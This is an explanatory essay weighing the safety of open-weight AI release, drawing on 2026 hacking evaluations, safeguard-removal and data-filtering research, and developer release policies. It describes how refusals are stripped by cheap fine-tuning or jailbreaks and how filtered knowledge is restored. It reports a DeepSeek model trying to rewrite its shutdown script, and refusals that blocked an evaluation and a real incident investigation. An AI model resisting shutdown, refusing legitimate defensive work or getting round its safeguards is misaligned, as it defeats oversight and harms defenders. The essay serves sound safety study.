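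The added harm could well come early, because anyone can misuse the weights from the first day, and an old model adds less harm once better ones are available. The benefits probably build up more slowly, because research findings take time to reach products. A release could therefore look bad after six months and good after five years. But if the early harm is catastrophic, the benefits won't make up for it over any realistic period, so the long-run argument doesn't address the concerns of people who fear such a catastrophe.

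Both quantities also depend on what would have happened otherwise. Openness should be compared with a closed developer that gives vetted researchers and defenders the access they need. Comparing it with one that shuts out researchers and refuses to help people under attack overstates its benefits. Compared with the first kind of developer, GLM-5.2 gave Hugging Face more speed and privacy, but that is less than the whole value of the analysis.

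The claim must also specify which models it covers. Brooks argued in 2023 that "existing AI" should be presumptively open, and the models of that year could do far less than GLM-5.2. Zuckerberg grew more cautious as he began to expect much more powerful systems. Someone could consistently believe that openness has made AI safer so far but will stop doing so at some level of ability. They should then say roughly what that level is.

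A testable version of this claim might be that, by the end of 2028, organisations that can run a capable open-weight model themselves will recover from AI-driven attacks faster than similar organisations that can't, and that the savings will exceed the damage from attacks that used open-weight models. Good incident reports would be enough to check the first part. The second is harder to check because it requires identifying the model each attacker used. Hugging Face could not identify the model used in its own case from its 17,000 log entries, and learned which it was only when OpenAI got in touch.

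## The case that open release makes AI less safe

Nvidia and the other signatories of the July letter concede that developers lose control of a model's weights once they publish them. Critics of open release base their case on this loss of control. They argue that if a model can do serious harm, someone has to be able to stop people from using it that way, and that publishing the weights gives up nearly every means of stopping them. Tests in 2026 found that open-weight models now have worrying abilities, mainly in hacking, but it is much harder to measure how much harm each new release adds.

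The argument has six steps:

1. Some models can help their users do serious harm, for example by breaking into company networks.
2. Once the weights are public, anyone can remove the safeguards trained into the model, and the ones on the developer's servers don't apply to downloaded copies.
3. Nobody can watch private copies, so misuse may stay hidden until there is a victim.
4. The developer can't recall the copies when misuse comes to light.
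5. Misuse can begin on the day of release, while research findings and better defences take longer to arrive.
6. Therefore publishing such a model makes people less safe, unless attackers could already do the same harm with something else.

Few people on either side dispute that developers lose control of a model once they release it openly. They disagree about whether today's models are dangerous enough for this to matter, and about what attackers already have.

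### Releases that nobody can undo

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one living in the United States. Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers worldwide. Anthropic could not have cut off access this way if it had published the weights.

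The episode also supports the case for open models. Customers who relied on Fable suddenly lost access to it because of a dispute they had no part in, which is what advocates of open models warn about.

Still, the two choices aren't symmetrical. A developer that keeps a model closed can publish it next year, while one that publishes it can't take it back. When nobody is sure how dangerous a model is, this is a reason to wait. Suppose the model has a probability p of turning out to be dangerous, publishing a dangerous model would do harm H, and each month of delay loses benefits worth B. If m months of testing would reliably reveal the danger, waiting is better when:

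p × H > m × B

If releasing a model has a 5% chance of causing harm as large as 100 months of its benefits, a delay of up to five months is worthwhile. But if the developer would learn nothing in that time, waiting only postpones both the benefits and the harm.

A model can also become more dangerous after release, even though its weights stay the same, because people find better ways to fine-tune it and connect it to better tools. Its hacking skill, however, gradually loses value as software makers fix the flaws it can find. Knowledge of how to make a pathogen more dangerous doesn't go out of date in this way, so a permanent release is more worrying in biology than in computer security.

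*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that misuse of open-weight models is a shared international concern because the risks spread across borders. Its priorities include testing models for the worst case before release, partly by deliberately retraining them to be harmful. Most of the 2026 evaluations didn't include this retraining because the models helped with attacks without it.

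### The tests of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2

The joint UK AISI / CAISI assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026 used two tests. ExploitBench contains 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. A model earns credit for each stage it reaches, from making the program crash to running its own code on the target. The other test was the 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Each model had ten attempts, with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. The table combines the institutes' figures with the averages that The Decoder reported:

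| Measure | GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | Leading US models (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average ExploitBench score (%) | 24.4 | 32.2 | 76.2 |
| Flaws used to run the model's own code, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. Four closed models had already done this, and the best two succeeded in six and seven attempts out of ten. But an attacker who can keep trying doesn't need a reliable model. If each attempt has a one in ten chance of success and the attempts are independent, ten of them give a 65% chance of at least one success.

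Attempts are also cheap. AISI estimates that, at advertised prices, a full-length attempt costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with $85 for the slightly older Claude models that they roughly matched.

Real networks should be harder to attack. The simulated one has no people defending it, was designed with a route to the goal, and doesn't penalise a model for setting off alarms, so nine failures that trigger alarms don't make the tenth attempt harder. The institutes conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directs it and gives it initial access.

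Kimi's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The American models' scores come from versions that lack their outer safeguards and aren't available to the public. An attacker with an ordinary Claude or ChatGPT account may well find Kimi more useful, despite its lower scores.

The nonprofit SaferAI came closer to measuring this difference. It gave GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive hacking and in biology useful for either medicine or weapons, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of them, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it. Yet SaferAI judged GLM-5.2 only a few months behind Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in ability.

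SaferAI's result for Opus 4.7 reflects the model's safeguards rather than its ability, because the model refused to take the test. Such refusals aren't purely beneficial, since similar ones hindered Hugging Face's investigation of a real attack. Safeguards also vary widely among closed models. The research group FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's refusals on many subjects, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. xAI and Google can still patch the models they host.

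### What newer open-weight models can do

Neither GLM-5.2 nor Kimi K3 could take over a browser in the joint test, but their successors have got further. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), published on 29 September, reports Anthropic's tests comparing Z.ai's next model with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected defenders that spring because of its hacking skill. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview in 56. On 100 tasks that required taking full control of other open-source programs, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero.

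Those rates are low, and the differences between the two models are too small to mean much. An experiment by one of Anthropic's researchers is more telling. The researcher had GLM-5.3 work on a copy of a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour on it themselves. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

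Anthropic sells a competing product, so it gains if customers think GLM-5.3 is dangerous. But CAISI also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking, and Anthropic's conclusion about its own Mythos Preview is unflattering, since it means a free model had almost caught up in five months.

In December 2026, AISI tested Kimi K3.1 Pro against Claude Mythos 5 on new simulated networks with better security. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi completed the attack on a small company network, Doing Life, in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Neither completed the attack on the hardest network, Zero Energy. Ten attempts are too few to show which model is better, but each successful attack with Kimi cost only about $42.

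AISI didn't have to modify or trick Kimi K3.1 Pro, because the model refused none of the tasks. Moonshot had filtered hacking material out of the training data before releasing the model. Evidently the company made the model less skilled this way but didn't also train it to refuse.

### Weak safeguards and removable safeguards

These refusal results are evidence about two companies' choices more than about openness. The institutes published their assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, four days before Moonshot planned to release the weights, so outsiders had not yet been able to fine-tune away its refusals. Moonshot could have trained K3 to refuse more, as OpenAI had done with gpt-oss a year earlier, and still released the weights.

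Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the safeguards on Z.ai's GLM-5.3 between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, and Chinese law gives it little reason to. Graham Webster of Stanford, cited by The Next Web, notes that China's rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic misuse in hacking or biology. Customers or regulators could give Z.ai more reason to publish a framework without asking anyone to stop publishing weights.

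Safeguard removal is a separate problem that even a careful developer can't avoid by training the model to refuse. AISI warns that people with the weights can often easily reverse that training. Vonk puts the price of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200, which is a lot for a teenager but not for a criminal gang. Better refusals in open-weight models would therefore probably prevent some harm by people with little skill or patience, but make little difference to the attackers who worry governments most.

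To find out how much risk openness itself adds, evaluators have to assume that an attacker has removed the model's safeguards, and then compare that model with whatever the attacker could have used instead.

### How to count the added harm

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out a way of making this comparison in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They define marginal risk as the extra risk that an open model creates relative to closed models and to older technology, such as search engines. If R is the expected harm from some kind of misuse, then:

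marginal risk = R(with the release) − R(without it)

A model that explains how to pick a lock has a marginal risk near zero, because the explanation is already in libraries. To estimate the difference in less obvious cases, the framework has six questions:

1. What is the threat, and who would carry it out?
2. How much of this harm would happen without open models?
3. How well do existing defences work against it?
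4. What evidence is there that open models add to it?
5. How easily could people defend themselves against the added harm?
6. What is uncertain, and what does the answer assume?

Kapoor and colleagues judged in early 2024 that existing research was too limited to measure how much open models add to the risk of several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. Many people who warned about open models at the time described what a model could help someone do, but didn't check whether the internet already made it easy.

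The newer tests fill part of this gap for hacking. They compare models with each other, and the estimate that a human expert would need 20 hours on the 32-step network gives some idea of how much labour a model saves. The tests don't measure how many people would carry out attacks if they had such a model, or how many real networks would withstand them. Sexual deepfakes are still the clearest case of open-weight models visibly adding to a harm.

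### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to build the most harmful version of the larger model that an outsider could make. It assumed an attacker with technical skill, plenty of computing power and the ability to collect specialist data. It first trained the model to comply with unsafe requests, then trained one version further on biology, with web access, and another on hacking challenges. OpenAI kept both versions private.

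It used the results to answer two questions. The first was whether either version reached "High" capability, a level at which OpenAI's internal rules require strong safeguards against severe harm. If so, the model would be too dangerous in itself. The second was whether the biology version was much more capable than open-weight models that people could already download. If so, releasing the model would noticeably add to the existing risk.

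On the first question, the hacking version performed about as well as OpenAI's closed o3 model and stayed below High. The biology results were closer to the line:

| Biology test | Comparison with people | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 350 questions on problems in virology experiments | Average score 40% | All models scored higher |
| Obscure practical knowledge | 80th-percentile PhD expert 63%, expert consensus 80% | All models scored between the two |
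| 108 questions on faulty published procedures | Median PhD expert 42% | All models scored lower |
| Questions on 52 unpublished procedures | 80th-percentile PhD expert 36.4% | All models scored lower |

The model had extensive knowledge but was worse than specialists at working out why a complicated experiment had failed. It also can't process images, which limits its use in a laboratory. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the model had not reached the High level. Three outside reviewers, METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, made 22 recommendations about the method. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as most urgent.

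The answer to the second question changed during the test. OpenAI first compared its model mainly with DeepSeek's R1-0528. SecureBio found that the harmful version of gpt-oss generally did better than an unmodified R1-0528, though it was less reliable than o3. Then Alibaba released Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot released Kimi K2. Both were competitive with the harmful gpt-oss, so OpenAI concluded that its release would not significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. The new models had reduced the marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss within weeks, although gpt-oss itself had become no safer.

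OpenAI's comparison probably overstates the difference that gpt-oss made. OpenAI fine-tuned its own model for harm but not the rival models, which an attacker could also have improved, and on at least one test the rivals had no access to the web. Mowshowitz nevertheless saw what looked like a substantial jump on one of the biology tests. He also quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thought there was about a 25% chance that people would later judge gpt-oss to have been High, but who also thought that releasing it made the world safer on balance.

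In 2025, OpenAI had reasonable evidence that gpt-oss added little to what a biological or cyber attacker could already do. That evidence may not apply to the next open-weight model. Fine-tuning builds on what a model has already learned, so the same procedure would produce a more dangerous result from a stronger model. OpenAI also tested gpt-oss with the attack methods of August 2025, and attackers now have better methods and better models to learn from.

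Newer open models may also add risk beyond that of existing ones. AISI calls Kimi K3.1 Pro the first open-weight model to reach the level of Mythos 5 on AISI's networks, so in that skill it did add to what attackers could download. But DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored higher than Kimi on Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting software flaws. A developer that chooses the test can therefore often find one on which its model adds nothing to what existing models can do.

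### Small steps that add up

A series of releases can raise the total risk a great deal even if each adds little. Suppose a rule lets developers publish any model that scores no more than three points above the best open-weight model on some test of dangerous ability. If each release scores the full three points higher than the last, ten releases raise the best score by 30 points without breaking the rule. Mowshowitz made this objection to gpt-oss, arguing that OpenAI released a model that was better than the existing ones, but not by enough to count, "and that process can then repeat."

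Developers still reason this way. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents another open-weight model, uses a marginal-risk approach to chemical weapons. It describes Beam's chemical knowledge as comparable to that of other open-weight models, and treats the wide availability of similar ability as a reason not to worry. The next developer can now add Beam to its own list of comparable models. Beam's developer also found that the model's knowledge remained at the level of publicly available science, a baseline that doesn't change when rivals release new models.

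The usual reply is that a single developer can't stop the process. If Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are going to publish anyway, a company that holds back loses the benefits of release and prevents almost no harm. Mowshowitz accepts that one developer can't stop the process, but argues that a stricter rule would have to be a norm that all developers follow. Without such a norm, marginal risk is a fair way to judge a particular release, though a poor measure of whether the whole practice is safe.

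Developers could avoid this problem by agreeing never to publish a model above a fixed level of ability, whatever others have already released. This is why OpenAI's first question matters more than its second. But the limit would bind only the developers who accept it. Once a reckless developer publishes a model above it, the others have to decide whether to respect a limit that no longer protects anyone.

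Comparisons based only on what an attacker could do with a model can also miss other harms. Mowshowitz thought the main harm from gpt-oss would come from competitors, who could learn from its reasoning and training methods and build stronger models sooner. They might then release those models with fewer safeguards.

### The lag as preparation time

AISI thinks the lag between closed and open-weight models, which is four to seven months in hacking, gives defenders time to prepare. When a closed model becomes able to break into some kind of system, defenders with access to it can look for the weak points and repair them. Once an open-weight model gains the same ability, attackers can use it without safeguards, but they will have less to attack if the defenders have worked fast enough.

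Anthropic used Mythos Preview in this way through Project Glasswing, which gave the model to trusted defenders. They found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before GLM-5.3 came out, the best example so far of the lag doing some good. But finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until someone writes a fix and the people who run the software install it, and five months is not long for that. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI points out that a hospital can't change its tactics within a week, as a ransomware gang can.

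The danger from open models can also change while their lag stays steady. In July AISI cautioned that it couldn't predict from its results whether open-weight models would repeat the big jump in hacking skill that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. By December Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched the newer Mythos 5. The week before publishing that result, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had completed the Zero Energy network, which neither Kimi nor Mythos 5 could do. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to reach the level of today's best closed ones in 2027, which gives defenders an approximate date to work towards.

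Preparation time helps only those who can get the better model. Anthropic chose who joined Glasswing, and in June the US government's order took Mythos 5 away from defenders as well as attackers. A hospital in Portugal or a small software company in Kenya may have no access to the strongest closed models during the months meant for preparation.

The reply that defenders need open models too is strongest here. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Open-weight defensive tools are also appearing, such as Cisco's Antares models, which search code for vulnerabilities. Even Fasano and colleagues, who object to how Z.ai released GLM-5.3, agree that its abilities can help people secure their systems.

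Papadatos calls Delangue's claim overstated and thinks companies "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". His argument is stronger on timing. An open release gives attackers and defenders the same model at the same time, and an attacker needs to find only one unpatched network. Delangue is right that the method that stopped one attack can be copied everywhere, but the organisations that most need it often have the fewest staff to copy it.

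A developer can give defenders a head start and still release the weights later. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it gave only selected security partners access, in controlled environments, Axios reports. By late September anyone could download the weights. A longer delay, with more partners in more countries, would give defenders some of the time that the lag now gives them by accident. It wouldn't prevent misuse after the release, and it would work only if other developers didn't publish an equally capable model in the meantime.

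## Whether safeguards can survive open release

Developers can't control what people do with a downloaded model, but they can remove dangerous material from its training data before release. If this gave lasting protection and left the model otherwise just as good, developers could publish the weights without giving up much safety or performance. Whether it works depends on how much useful ability the model loses and how hard it is for an attacker to restore the dangerous ability.

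A safeguard's tamper resistance is the amount of fine-tuning it can withstand, and for most safeguards it is low. Training a model to refuse requests leaves the knowledge in its weights. So does most "unlearning", which is further training meant to erase a subject from a finished model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that when independent teams attack these methods, the most resistant methods last for several hundred fine-tuning steps, each a small update to the weights.

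### Models that never learned the material

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried removing the knowledge before training instead. They worked with text on topics close to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself, such as virus genetics, and built a filter with two stages:

1. Another language model drew up a list of telltale terms from 24,453 documents on these topics. Any document with fewer than two of the terms went straight into the training data, as about 92% did.
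2. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 examples, read the remaining documents and rejected the ones it judged dangerous.

Running this filter took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

The researchers then built several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens of text. One used unfiltered text. For the most strictly filtered model, they skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list flagged, which was 8.4% of the text collection used in the main phase of training. For a milder version, they used the classifier in the final phase, which kept some harmless biology text that the word list alone would have removed.

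Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the standard four-choice test, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped questions whose answers other models could guess without reading the question. They also ran a version that never showed the model the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. Filtering made no noticeable difference to general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

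To attack the models, the researchers fine-tuned them for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models protected by circuit breaking, a method applied after training that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes dangerous text. Circuit breaking also failed quickly under fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which taught the filtered models nothing dangerous. A company adapting a circuit-breaking model to its own documents could therefore remove the protection by accident.

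### When the user supplies the missing information

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the summary was in the prompt. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods work better together. But an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the summary got past every defence the researchers tried.

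O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper could read it themselves. That is only partly reassuring, since a model can explain a paper to someone who wouldn't understand it. But a model that knows no virology may be bad at finding the right paper, as human novices are. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports no known direct test of this in large models.

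The weakness is useful to a closed developer. It can filter sensitive papers out of its model's training data and then connect a database of them for customers it trusts, so legitimate virologists lose little. The developer of an open-weight model can't tell who is running a copy, so filtering the same material may hurt the model's users more.

### The price of putting the knowledge back

The attack used about 0.06% as much text as the original training, which O'Brien and colleagues admit isn't much. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) put the computing cost of one such run at about $50. That cost grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters a model uses at a time. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses fifteen times as many as the attacked model, so the same attack on it would cost about $750 if the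 same amount of text were enough, though the attacker would need many more machines to hold the model.

An attacker may find it harder to gather the text than to pay for the computing. The dataset and tests that O'Brien and colleagues borrowed had cost more than $200,000 to make, though that included writing test questions, which an attacker doesn't need. The researchers guess that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and get help from experts. Dangerous material could be harder to assemble than the text they used, which was a harmless stand-in.

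An attacker may not face this obstacle with protein language models, which learn from the sequences of amino acids in proteins instead of from words. These models help scientists design medicines, but could also help someone design a pathogen. Maiwald and colleagues trained them with and without viral proteins, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. At the largest size, excluding viral proteins made the model clearly worse at predicting the effects of mutations in those proteins, but left its predictions for other proteins unchanged.

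They then fine-tuned the filtered models on the sequences they had left out. Fully restoring the largest model took 12 to 20 hours on a single high-end processor and cost $47 to $79. The sequences came from the same database as the rest of the training data, so nobody had to create or commission new data. Most of the ability lost through filtering concerned retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and there was almost no loss for the family that includes influenza.

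Developers already rely on data filtering as a safeguard. The developers of the open models Evo 2 and ESM3-open left viral data out of training, and the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) says that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify publishing weights. Getting around the filtering may not even require fine-tuning. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports that harmful knowledge can persist in a filtered model's hidden layers, where common techniques can recover it.

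### What filtering does to useful abilities

Two experiments from 2026 used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, because small models can learn enough of it for researchers to measure how much is lost. Both used biology to represent the related, useful knowledge that a developer wants to keep.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, hid individual medical words and phrases in the training data instead of deleting whole documents. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. When they deleted whole documents, the equivalent figure was about one-thirtieth. The filtered models scored near chance on medical exams and showed no noticeable loss on other subjects. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging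 for the use of filtering on much larger models.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added a second defence. After every 50 ordinary training steps they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed medical documents, changing the weights to make that text less likely. To measure tamper resistance, they fine-tuned each model on medical papers and looked for the smallest number of tokens n at which

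L(filtered model after n tokens) ≤ L(unfiltered model)

where L is the error in predicting medical papers that the model hasn't seen. The table gives their results for models of about a billion parameters. The middle columns show how much worse each model did on questions than an unfiltered one, so a high number is the aim for medicine and a cost everywhere else:

| Method | General subjects | Biology | Medicine | Tokens needed to undo it |
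|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing documents | +0.03 | +0.44 | +1.27 | 0.10 million |
| Removing words | +0.12 | +1.01 | +3.04 | 0.23 million |
| Removing documents, then unlearning | +0.16 | +1.13 | +4.69 | 0.15 million |
| Removing documents, with DETER | +0.16 | +0.59 | +4.09 | 2.09 million |

Models lose little knowledge of general subjects, but they lose some biology under every method. A developer that removes knowledge about pathogens should therefore expect its model to lose some ordinary biology too. The loss in these experiments is probably larger than a real filter would cause, because Glarou and Jaggi cut a fifth of the training text to remove a whole field.

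Undoing DETER took twenty times as much fine-tuning as undoing filtering alone, but only three times as much in the smallest model tested. If this advantage kept growing with model size, it could give a large model real protection, but Kimi K3.1 Pro is roughly 2,700 times the size of the largest model tested. The fine-tuning that undid DETER also used only 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of what the model was trained on.

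The 100,000 tokens that undid ordinary filtering here are far fewer than the 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*. The models and subjects differ, but much of the gap probably comes from the different tests. A model can quickly get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style without learning many facts, but it needs facts to answer questions. Claims about tamper resistance therefore mean little unless they specify what the attacker was trying to recover.

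Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge in a part of the model that the developer can remove. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, trained models with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, deleting a module had nearly the same effect as never training on its subject. Some unwanted text will always be mislabelled, and *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) found that a similar design gave a better trade-off than filtering when this happened.

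If a model's knowledge of virology were in a separate module, a developer could publish the model without that module and offer the full version to vetted laboratories. The open version would be worse than the closed one for ethical reasons, much as the argument about performance predicts, but only in virology. Roland and colleagues tested their models against only about half a million tokens of fine-tuning, and they expect a more determined attacker to recover some of the removed knowledge.

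### Facts, skills and tendencies

Filtering training data should work best on knowledge that a model can get only from particular documents. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* gives biology as an example, because much of it consists of specific findings about protocols, reagents and conditions that nobody could work out by reasoning alone. The company calls this a hypothesis. A model that reasons well enough might still reconstruct some of what the developer removed.

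Hacking is different because it draws on ordinary programming. A model that can find and fix a bug in a program already has much of what it needs to exploit the bug. Moonshot's figures for Kimi K3.1 Pro fit this. Without filtering, the model would have gained 57 points over Kimi K3 on the company's test of exploiting software flaws, and filtering reduced that gain by only about a sixth. Roland and colleagues had some success removing cybersecurity knowledge, but it was knowledge of research papers on the subject, and they didn't test whether the model could break into anything.

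Filtering also does little about tendencies, such as a readiness to insult people or go along with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that another team had trained on data without toxic and harmful text, and found that these models didn't consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. Earlier studies had found that such models were sometimes easier to trick, possibly because a model has to recognise abuse to avoid it. The same doesn't seem to hold for facts, because Rathi and Radford's filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did.

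*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* concludes from the studies so far that removing an entire scientific field from the training data can give durable protection, while removing a narrow topic within one does not. It also cites OpenAI's fine-tuning test of gpt-oss as a case where a filter was ineffective. Developers would like to delete a few hundred dangerous papers and keep the rest of virology, but a filter that narrow may fail.

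### What open developers have done

Most open developers say little about any of this. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reviewed the reports for ten of the most downloaded language model families of 2025. The reports for six families mentioned choosing training data for safety, some in three sentences or fewer. None mentioned training for tamper resistance, and only gpt-oss came with a published test of what hostile fine-tuning could do. Developers may do more than they report.

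*Deep Ignorance*, a summary by EleutherAI, the nonprofit that co-led the study, adds that no developer had described how its filter worked, how much text it removed, or what effect it had. Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for the study, called the companies "incredibly secretive" in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). By that standard, Moonshot's scores with and without filtering were unusually informative.

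DeepSeek published a policy on 3 December 2026 that treats open release as a separate decision from selling access. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that the company will test every model without its server filters before publishing it. In an outside evaluation described in ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the filters and 12% with them.

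The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area it sorts models into three levels:

- L1 models are weaker than the strongest existing open-weight model. DeepSeek may publish them once they pass its safety assessment.
- L2 models match or beat the strongest open-weight model but not the best closed ones. They need an extra analysis against fixed limits, called red lines, and approval from an internal ethics committee.
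- L3 models match or beat the best closed ones. DeepSeek won't publish their weights unless it has documented a safety margin between the remaining risk and the red lines.

If the risk is too high, DeepSeek can delay the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026). The boundary between L1 and L2 rises whenever anyone publishes a stronger model, a weakness L1 shares with all marginal-risk rules. The red lines are supposed to stay fixed. DeepSeek will judge its own compliance, and 刘 doubts that companies will always keep such promises when doing so conflicts with their commercial interests.

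One developer's filter also achieves little if attackers can download an unfiltered model that is about as good, so filtering would work best if most open developers removed the same material.

### What specialists regard as unsolved

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists sixteen open problems, several of which concern filtering training data. Larger models learn more from each example, so they may need a filter that lets less through. A developer may not find out that its filter failed until the end of an expensive training run. Filters also have to work in many languages and on images as well as text. Nobody can predict when a model will develop a dangerous ability from text that looked harmless.

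Outsiders also can't verify a developer's claim to have filtered its data. Cryptographers have designed ways to prove that a training run left out certain material without revealing the rest, but they require far too much computing to use on trillions of pieces of data. It is also hard to trace a modified model back to its source, because common changes such as compressing a model or merging it with another can erase a watermark.

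In 2026, specialists drew up international research priorities in Singapore that describe careful data filtering as the safeguard currently hardest to remove after release. They still advise against relying on prevention once weights are public. Among other measures, they suggest screening orders placed with DNA manufacturers, which could stop someone from building a pathogen whichever model they had used.

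### Releasing a model in stages

A developer that can't make its safeguards permanent can at least delay the irreversible step. In a staged release, it widens access gradually and publishes the weights only if the earlier stages go well. Thinking Machines, which released the open-weight Inkling models in 2026, describes stages like these:

1. Selected defenders use the model through the developer's service and fix the weaknesses it finds.
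2. Vetted defenders fine-tune it on the developer's servers, for instance to build tools that detect attacks.
3. Vetted safety researchers examine its internal workings.
4. The public uses it while the developer watches for misuse.
5. The developer publishes the weights if the evidence supports it.

The order of the stages can vary, and a model may never reach the last one. Fine-tuning on the developer's servers gives customers much of what they want from open weights, and the developer can still revoke access. Thinking Machines sells such a service, so it has a commercial reason to recommend it.

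A developer could also let people download most of a model's layers and keep a few on its own servers, so that the model doesn't run without them. But attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers, and sending data back and forth for every word makes the model slow. The developer could instead publish the whole model in encrypted form, but the methods for running encrypted models can handle only tens of millions of parameters.

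Supervised public testing reveals more about careless users and unexpected faults than about deliberate misuse. Someone planning a serious crime has good reason to wait until they can download the model and use it unmonitored, so developers learn little from a trial without incidents about the people they most need to worry about. Thinking Machines also hasn't settled what evidence should allow a model to move from one stage to the next.

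The stages also have to last long enough for defenders to act on what they learn. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro for only twelve days before it published the weights.
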